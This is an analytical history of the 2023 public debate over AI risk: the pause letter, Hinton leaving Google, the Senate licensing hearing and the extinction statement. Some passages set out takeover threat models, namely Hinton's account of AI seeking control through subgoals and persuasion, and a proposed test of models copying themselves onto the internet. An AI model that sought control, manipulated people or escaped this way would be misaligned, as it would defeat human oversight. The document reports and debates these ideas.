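# AI Twitter from April to June 2023: Hinton's exit, the extinction statement, and the split between doomers and accelerationists

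## The camps and the platform in April 2023

AI Twitter was the loose network of researchers, executives, investors, journalists and anonymous accounts who argued about artificial intelligence on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. Its members had quarrelled for years over existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Few people outside the field paid much attention until the quarrel reached newspaper front pages between April and June 2023. Much of it was between people who already knew and often disliked one another.

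Two OpenAI products had led to this. The San Francisco company released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained users faster than any previous application. In mid-March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that could compose songs, summarise long documents and do well on exams written for people, including the bar exam. Rival firms rushed to release their own products.

At the end of March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter proposed using the pause to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The first signatories listed included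 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Musk, as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565.

Pranksters added the names of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping to the letter's early signatures, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The article also reported that the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5 million. That money fed a suspicion that Musk wanted to hold back OpenAI, which he had co-founded and then left on bad terms. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, called the idea "hilarious" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

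Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, raised the more interesting objection that a pause could not hold. They argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, that the know-how had already spread, and that a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, in the same class as GPT-3, ran on a 2020 laptop. This is a good argument against recalling models that people already have, but a weaker one against pausing the next and largest training runs. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pointed out in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that only a handful of companies could carry out those runs. They also proposed defining "more powerful" by a threshold on the total computation used in training.

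Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about such systems for two decades, thought the letter far too mild and declined to sign. In an article that TIME published on 29 March, he argued that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He reasoned that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human beings, and that an AI that doesn't care will use the world for its own purposes. Engineers normally learn from a failed first attempt, but in this case nobody would survive to do so. He guessed that solving the safety problem could take thirty years or more, so a six-month pause would not help. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs with no exemption for militaries, a cap on computing power that would fall over time, and tracking of every GPU sold (the chips developers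 use to train AI). If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster anyway, he wrote, governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

Critics quoted that passage as a call for violence, and some told their readers that Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear first strikes. He replied on Twitter on 30 and 31 March that he meant the lawful force that backs any treaty, and conventional strikes against a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The article does not call for nuclear first strikes. He conceded that bombing a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

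### Three camps and their labels

Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had signed the pause letter, were prominent in the AI safety camp, whose main concern was the danger of advanced AI that people cannot control. Its members held that the laboratories were racing to build such systems and that both of the other camps refused to face this. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the money and time available. They did not always agree. On the movement's forum, which carried a copy of Yudkowsky's article titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter compared the article's mention at a White House press briefing to a scene from *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film about an ignored warning, and hoped that this time people would listen. Another was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community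 wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes.

The AI ethics camp argued that AI was already doing harm through biased systems, underpaid data work, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few firms. Its best-known accounts belonged to Timnit Gebru, who led the research institute DAIR, the linguist Emily Bender, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google and by then at the AI firm Hugging Face. All three had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of ever larger language models, and were annoyed that the pause letter cited it in its first footnote. They and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for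 synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Fox Business quoted this passage at more length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

The accelerationists were the newest camp. They wanted AI developed as fast as possible and saw slowing it as the greater danger, since they expected technology to solve poverty, war and climate change. Their movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began with a tweet in May 2022 by a pseudonymous account named Beff Jezos. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay that RealClearBooks reprinted in 2024, recounts that the first responses were partly bafflement. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was by now just a buzzword. The essay also reports that Gebru called the movement "absolutely bonkers". In July 2022 Beff argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and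 tenets* that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and that acceleration continues the process. Even if the physics is right, this tendency is no reason to want its results.

A shared dislike did at least as much to hold the group together. On 3 March 2023 Beff Jezos joined a live audio discussion on Twitter with another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose own essay followed in June. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled that the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety" and over their contempt for a "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control others' lives. That description is broad enough to include the ethics camp as well.

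Accelerationists chose the label "e/acc" for themselves, as a play on effective altruism, and many put it in their display names. "Doomer" was older internet slang for fatalists about peak oil, overpopulation or ecological collapse. Accelerationists applied it, along with "decel" (for decelerationist), to people who thought AI might well cause human extinction. Many of them rejected the word "doomer", but its use spread beyond their opponents. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a newsletter column with some sympathy for the pause, paraphrased Bender as objecting that "doomer-ism like this" makes AI companies look more powerful than they are.

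### The quarrel between ethics and safety

The pause letter set the two camps that worried about AI against each other instead of uniting them against the camp that did not. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints on each side. Ethics researchers accused the safety camp of giving probabilities for catastrophe without evidence, of being a narrow set of well-off, highly educated white men who mistook their own fears for humanity's, and of drawing money and attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Some traced the safety camp's whole programme to eugenics. Safety researchers answered that the ethics camp dismissed catastrophe without an argument, used words like "fetish" and "fearmongering" instead of rebuttals, and called language models "spicy autocorrect" without considering what they might become. In their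 view, fixing only today's harms was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Having laid out this two-sided picture, Bristow and her colleagues reject it.

 

Both sides distrust the companies, want binding regulation and back many of the same proposals, and whole groups, including open-source developers, security specialists and e/acc, fit neither stereotype. The pause letter supports Bristow and colleagues on this. Its demands included independent audits, liability for harm and watermarking, which the ethics camp could also support, and its signatories included Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about language models, and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Narayanan also fits neither camp neatly. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, he called the long-term concerns "valid" but complained that people used them to divert attention from present harms.

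But the paper also identifies a disagreement that civility would not resolve. Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to produce autonomous agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at close to zero. How urgent the problem is and what regulation would be proportionate depend heavily on who is right. So sorting people into two camps describes them poorly, but it does reflect a real dispute. The paper includes no survey of how many people were on each side.

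### Twitter under Musk

Twitter's blue tick had once meant that the company had checked who was behind a notable account. From late 2022 anyone could buy one for $8 a month, and on 20 April 2023 Twitter began removing the old ticks from people who had not paid. Paying accounts also ranked higher in replies. These changes made it harder for newcomers to the AI argument to tell which accounts belonged to experts.

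For researchers, the bigger change was to the API, the interface through which outside software collects tweets in bulk. Twitter had given academics free access to its full archive. A University of Warwick team had used that access to study earlier AI controversies, including the one over *Stochastic Parrots*, and noted in Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023) that Twitter was about to end it. Under the prices Twitter announced at the end of March, a $100-a-month plan allowed users to read 10,000 tweets, and bulk access cost far more. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist who studies misinformation, told Reuters that her field was "operating with one hand tied behind our back".

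As a result, most of what survives of the quarter's argument is what people chose to save in news reports, newsletters, volunteer transcripts, and copies of single posts on archiving sites. Yudkowsky's clarifications are easy to find because a forum reposted them. Famous accounts and quotable insults are overrepresented, and few replies from ordinary users remain. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check those examples.

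### Two studies of the tweets

Two teams collected large numbers of tweets. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (Jess and Bayhan, 2024) covers the two weeks on either side of 28 March, when the pause letter reached the mainstream press. The researchers searched for tweets containing "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" along with terms such as "LLM" (large language model), and mapped the replies, retweets and mentions among 1,323 accounts. They used software to score the tone of each tweet from −1 (wholly negative) to 1 (wholly positive).

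The tone of the tweets barely changed, with a daily average between 0.02 and 0.18 on the authors' preferred scoring program. Use of the words "risk", "danger" and "harm" jumped on 28 March, then returned to its usual level the next day. The authors attribute much of the jump to retweets of a few influential accounts, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same words as dispersed across the network, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The flat tone is also weak evidence, because the two scoring programs they used disagreed sharply on a tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT, with one rating it neutral and the other strongly negative. The search terms did not include "pause" or "letter", so the study must have missed many tweets about the letter. The authors say they could cover only a single month because academic access ended.

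In a second, much larger study, *ChatGPT in the public eye* (2024), Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues gathered 368,359 English tweets about ChatGPT or GPT-4 from 13 February to 4 June 2023. They removed duplicates and tweets that drew no engagement, then used ChatGPT to sort the remaining 178,416 into topics. "Ethics", which covered bias, transparency and accountability, made up 13.59 per cent. "Concerns", which included invented citations, banal prose and offensive answers, made up 28.25 per cent. The rest dealt with what the tool could do, its use in industry, comparisons with rivals, and miscellaneous topics.

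That puts about two tweets in five under a critical heading, but the figure overstates how critical the wider talk was. The team had searched for tweets containing evaluative words, including "great", "impressed", "bad", "wrong", "fake" and "dangerous", so a plain remark about using ChatGPT for homework may not have been included. Software rated only 52 per cent of the "Concerns" tweets and 42 per cent of the "Ethics" tweets as negative, together about a fifth of all the tweets analysed. Not all the ethical complaints came from the ethics camp's side of politics, as some users objected to sexist answers and others to a "left wing bias".

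Academics and media commentators wrote many of the most popular "Ethics" tweets, and a typical "Ethics" tweet drew more engagement than a typical "Concerns" tweet. Extinction hardly appears in the published examples. The people Cohen and colleagues quote on "more existential concerns" were worried about human originality and automated lobbying. Tweets on all topics became more positive between 15 and 20 May, the week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate, but Cohen and colleagues link the change to Google's rival chatbot Bard, which many users found worse than ChatGPT.

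Both teams searched by product or company name, so they missed arguments about extinction that never mentioned ChatGPT, GPT-4 or OpenAI. Neither team sorted accounts into safety, ethics and accelerationist camps, so the size of each camp on Twitter that April remains a guess. Neither followed individual users to see whether they changed their minds.

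## May 2023: Hinton leaves Google and Altman asks for licences

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after ten years. Hinton, who was 75, had done fundamental work on back-propagation, the method neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain) use to learn from their errors. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and newspapers often called him the "godfather of AI". According to Fortune (2023), he told the Times that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

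Some readers took this as a protest against his employer, and Hinton corrected them on Twitter the same day. He wrote that the reporter, Cade Metz, had implied he left to criticise Google, when he actually wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had "acted very responsibly". He then defended the Times against a claim that it was garbage, saying that he might have over-reacted and was "just correcting a nuance". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction preserved the exchange.

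Hinton also left partly because of his age. He mentioned it at the time, and in a later interview for the University of Edinburgh he said that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. His resignation therefore isn't evidence that he had seen something frightening inside Google. He based his warning on a general argument about how machines learn.

### From brains to digital copies

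Hinton had long assumed that computer models were weaker than the brain, and that making them more brain-like would make them smarter. Two days after the Times article, he told a conference run by MIT Technology Review why he no longer believed this. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. He suspected that their way of learning was better. But a model also takes in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the amount it knows is poor evidence that it learns more from the same material.

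His argument about copying is stronger. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Many computers can run identical copies of a network, each studying different data. In a later podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton explained that each copy works out how it would change its weights to learn from its data, and then all the copies adopt the average of those changes. If the network has a trillion connections, the copies exchange about a trillion bits, and each ends up with what all of them learned. People cannot do this, because no two brains are wired alike. Someone who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it in words, which Hinton called "a long, painful process".

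This is a fair account of how developers train large models on many machines at once. It fits the chatbots of May 2023 less well, because they did not immediately share what users told them with one another. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators two weeks later that GPT-4 was a poor source of recent news because its training had stopped in 2021.

Hinton shortened his timeline accordingly. Thalen's *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* quotes him telling the Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His new, tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Much of the change came before he resigned. In a CBS interview from 25 March, which a forum user transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he had already said "20 years or less"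 and declined to rule out five years.

Hinton's warning depended on how AI systems would pursue goals, since being smarter than people need not make them harmful. He expected developers to let the systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a larger one, because this would make them more effective. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* cited AutoGPT and BabyAGI, experimental programs that already strung simple tasks together. More control helps with almost any goal, so Hinton thought a capable system would soon start seeking it. The system could learn from novels and Machiavelli how to talk people into acting for it, so it would not need weapons. At worst, he said, humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

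LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he completely disagreed that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter, and predicted "a new renaissance for humanity". As worded, this objection misses Hinton's argument, which also assumes that machines will have goals and that control will help achieve them. The main question is whether developers can build very capable systems whose subgoals stay within limits, and neither man had an experiment in May 2023 that could settle it.

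### Near-term fears and the replies on Twitter

Hinton's immediate fears did not depend on superhuman AI. He told the Times that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He thought chatbots might take over the rote work of paralegals, translators and personal assistants. He also worried about bad actors, both individuals and governments. In March he had told CBS that Vladimir Putin would immediately use autonomous weapons if he had them.

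Laws against fakes or robot soldiers would do little about a machine that seeks control, and Hinton admitted he had no solution to that danger. He had not signed the pause letter. He told the conference that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing and AI could improve medicine. His one hope was that rival countries would cooperate to prevent a machine takeover, because it would be bad for all of them.

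The ethics camp saw Hinton's warning as an old one that was now being better received. Timnit Gebru had left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. Gebru said Google had fired her over an email to colleagues about "silencing marginalized voices", as The Next Web (2020) reported. Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with her, tweeted that the team had started to say "resignated" to describe Gebru's departure. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after she used a script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021).

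Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging company Signal and another former Google employee, tweeted that she was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern". She wrote that women including Gebru, Mitchell and herself had raised the alarm years earlier and suffered retaliation for it. Another user called Hinton's concerns "the very same" ones that Google had silenced Gebru's team over, which is only partly right. Both warned about misinformation, but Gebru's camp thought the idea of machines seeking control was a distraction. Whittaker's narrower complaint holds up better. She accepted that AI posed risks and objected to whom people listened to. Gebru and Hinton were also treated differently. Gebru lost her job in the middle of a dispute and then faced a wave of online harassment, while Hinton had kept his criticisms private until he retired, and left on good terms.

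People in the safety camp had been studying Hinton's views since the CBS interview. The forum user who transcribed it was trying to work out whether he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 1 per cent, or above 10. His views mattered to them because nobody could accuse him of not understanding neural networks. The accelerationists' reaction that week is harder to trace. Thalen's round-up of the Twitter reaction quoted none of them, and reporters turned for an optimist's view to LeCun, who did not need the e/acc label.

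### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Two weeks after the Times interview, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also testified. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the session. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

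Blumenthal also read Altman his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in several ways, but he did not mention extinction.

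Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Finally, he called for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

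Altman (2023) made a softer proposal in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration is less strict than licensing because a company only has to tell the government what it is building, without waiting for permission.

The scope of licensing depended on the threshold. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest line to draw was the amount of computation that goes into a model, although the line would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human abilities),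 and not for current models. But earlier in the hearing he had named the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns, so a persuasion threshold might already have covered GPT-4, despite his wish to exempt current models.

Montgomery argued for regulating uses of AI instead of the technology, an approach IBM called precision regulation. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, companies would assess the impact of those uses, and people would always know when they were dealing with a machine. She said existing regulators could do most of this without a new agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Her approach suits harms such as those from biased lending software, for which the lender is already liable. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud,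 which makes it hard to regulate by use. The approach would also do little about the long-term danger Hinton described, which could arise before a company has put a system to any particular use.

Marcus proposed a review before mass release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release, and money for research on trustworthy AI. He said he had signed the pause letter "spiritually, not literally", and cared more about delaying releases to 100 million people than about stopping research. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he thought that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length.

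### The regulatory capture charge

A company that asks for regulation invites the suspicion that it wants regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Set out in full, the charge against Altman runs like this:

1. Licences, tests and audits cost much the same whether a firm is large or small.
2. OpenAI and Google can pay those costs, but a start-up or a group of volunteers often cannot.
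3. An agency with little expertise of its own will come to depend on the firms it oversees.
4. Altman knows all this, and asks for licences because of it.

On this view, licensing would protect the leading firms from competition more than it would protect the public from AI. Marcus raised the point about costs at the hearing, warning of rules that only "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, added that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientists. Hawley preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus thought this would be too slow because a lawsuit can take a decade.

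The claim about Altman's motive is the weakest of the four, and the charge does not depend on it. Altman testified that he held no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus, often a critic, vouched for his sincerity about the dangers. A rule he proposed sincerely could still entrench his company, and the dangers could be real even if his motive were selfish. The point about expertise is serious, but it applies equally to the existing regulators that IBM preferred.

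Altman replied by pointing to the threshold, below which start-ups, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and he listed a burden that only large firms could bear as one of the risks of a new agency.

That works for a hobbyist, or for a start-up building on someone else's model. It helps much less if a start-up wants to overtake OpenAI, because the start-up would have to cross the licensing threshold to do so. Open-source developers near the frontier would have a different problem, since nobody can take back a published model when an agency withdraws its licence. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models anyway, because of the resources required. If so, how much a licence adds to the barrier depends on how compliance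 costs compare with training costs, and nobody at the hearing gave a figure for either. Marc Andreessen made a more hostile version of the charge in his essay that June.

### What Altman has told Congress since

Altman did not testify to Congress again until 8 May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). At that hearing, on the race with China, he said that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasted this with his "number one" recommendation of 2023. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) recalled that the 2023 hearing had felt like the highlight of his life, and called what followed an about-face.

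Altman has kept to his new position, which favours testing but not an agency that can refuse permission. In June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). In July he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). In September he confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Later that month he wrote that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

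This is awkward for Altman, but also for the charge that he was seeking regulatory capture. If he had wanted licences to keep out competitors, it is odd that he dropped the idea. But asking for them may have carried little risk in 2023, when Congress was far from passing anything. The politics had also changed. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, observed that under President Biden senators had discussed how to rein AI in, and under President Trump how to build it out. The record is at least as consistent with an executive adapting to his audience as with a plan to shut out rivals.

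### Hinton's warning and Coxon's

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg gives no count for Hinton. A fair one would be hard to make, because Hinton's warning spread mainly through newspapers and television, and his tweet of 1 May only corrected the record.

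Lichtenberg attributes this more to a change in the public than to a change in the argument. In May 2023 people were mostly astonished by AI, but by September 2026 large majorities opposed a data centre being built near them. He adds that a post can spread widely for arbitrary reasons, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Hinton's.

Lichtenberg underrates the political response in 2023. Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House had all contacted Hinton by 4 May 2023, according to The Decoder (2023), and on 16 May Blumenthal read out Altman's line about the existence of humanity. Lichtenberg nevertheless treats it as new that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. The difference in 2023 was that Blumenthal took Altman's line to be about jobs.

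Lichtenberg also says Hinton put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent in May 2023, but that date is probably too early. When CBS asked him for a number that March, Hinton laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". Truth or Fiction's detailed account of the Times interview mentions no estimate either. In a later talk, Hinton said he put the risk above 50 per cent himself, but gave 10 to 20 per cent to take account of people who thought it was lower. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dates the remark to 2024.

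So the number newspapers attach to Hinton is a compromise between his own p(doom), meaning his stated probability of an AI catastrophe, and other people's. Fortune reported that in a later CBS interview he said AI had developed even faster than he expected and AGI could arrive in ten years or less. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) still gave his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, along with his comment to CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

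## 30 May 2023: the extinction statement and the replies to it

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement whose signatories included Hinton and Altman. The full text is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman's signature was news in itself because he had not mentioned extinction when senators asked about his worst fear.

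The statement proposes no policy, gives no probability and doesn't describe how AI might kill people. CAIS left these out on purpose because its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger or the remedy. He told the New York Times that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The pause letter had included a list of proposals, and critics had objected to many of them.

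David Krueger, a computer science professor, helped push for the statement, according to The Columbian, and appears to have suggested that it be a single sentence. He said people used to mock him for worrying about the subject. He later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to open up discussion and also to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Krueger's account helps explain the second aim. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out". Researchers who worry in private and assume their colleagues would laugh can speak more freely once they see those colleagues' names on a public list.

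More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day, including Bengio and the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and AI professors from Chinese universities. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after the pranks on the pause letter. Yudkowsky had refused to sign that letter but signed this statement, as Worley (2023) noted in *Statement on AI Risk*. He was able to sign because the statement contained no demand he thought too weak.

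Neither LeCun nor Meta's leadership signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* pointed out that Gary Marcus had not signed either, although he had just asked the Senate for more regulation.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, retweeted the statement and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported his response a week later, along with a change of tone in Washington, where a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk from AGI. But the White House had published that plan a week before the statement, so the statement could not have prompted it.

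People can sign a sentence this short and mean different things by it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then wrote in a 1 June blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He explained that he had read the statement as putting AI in the same bucket as pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered "a really low bar", and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". A signature is therefore good evidence that the signer ranks AI with pandemics as a public priority, but weaker evidence that they fear extinction. Nobody knows how many others read the statement as Schneier did, because CAIS did not ask signatories for a probability.

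### The replies on Twitter

An obvious retort was that people who believed this should stop building the technology. Three of the signatories ran companies that were racing to build it. In its newsletter, CAIS described AI development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all the companies slowed down but each has a selfish reason not to. That may explain why a sincere executive carries on, but it is not much of an excuse. The same newsletter drew on an article by the researcher Katja Grace, who compared the race to a crowd on a frozen lake with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice and drown, so even a selfish person should walk carefully. CAIS also criticised OpenAI by name for releasing plugins that let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases, days after the company's head of alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend)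 had warned against "scrambling to integrate LLMs everywhere".

Others called the statement marketing, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Timnit Gebru made a similar argument at a conference in June. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she called the talk of existential threat a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of those who switch from praising AI to warning about it. The accusation could fit Altman, but it fits Hinton badly, since he had just given up his job, and it hardly fits the climate scientists. The related charge of regulatory capture has little support here, because the statement recommends no regulation.

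LeCun objected that the discussion was premature. He tweeted that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist, and that there was no point discussing how to make it safe until there was a basic design for even "dog-level AI". He was right that engineers struggle to test safeguards on a machine nobody knows how to build. But the signatories had asked for the risk to be made a priority, which also involves laws, treaties and institutions, and these can take longer to build than software. Hendrycks made this point in the press release: "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19."

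Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a milder version of this argument, which Schneier quoted with approval. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent harms deserved more weight. They were guessing at what the signatories believed, and Hinton, for one, no longer thought smarter-than-human machines were far off.

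Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, responded by tweeting that the existential risks he thought of were the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid. He said AI would be a key part of the solution to them, and that anyone who wanted humanity to thrive for the next thousand years should make AI go faster. The form of the argument is sound, because if AI removes more risk than it adds, slowing it down makes everyone less safe. But Ng did not estimate either amount, and considering a thousand years weakens his case. Over that period, delaying AI by five or ten years would barely reduce protection against asteroids, while a mistake with AI could deprive humanity of the whole thousand years. Ng needed to show that the risk from AI was very small, which he did not try to do in the tweet.

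One commenter under Schneier's post also objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, arguing that those are identifiable threats, whereas machine learning is just a broad tool. The difference matters for policy. Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, and civilians have little use for warheads, but software is easy to copy and millions of people like using it. This counts against the press release, in which Hendrycks cited international cooperation on nuclear weapons as a precedent, but it doesn't refute the statement itself, which only compares how much priority the risks deserve.

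From the other side, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira complained that the statement did not go far enough, because a government can call AI risk a priority and still let companies build the technology. Yo Shavit, who worked on AI policy, wanted the safety camp to ask for less. He told people who would accept only a moratorium, or licences for everyone, to go back to LessWrong, the forum where many of them had started. He thought those who gloated over the press coverage were annoying people they needed as allies. Many sceptics about extinction already supported liability, audits, safety research funding and the reporting of large training runs, and he urged the camp to settle for those measures. Jess Whittlestone, another policy researcher, was pleased by the attention to extreme risks but disheartened that the quarrel with people focused on other harms had become more heated.

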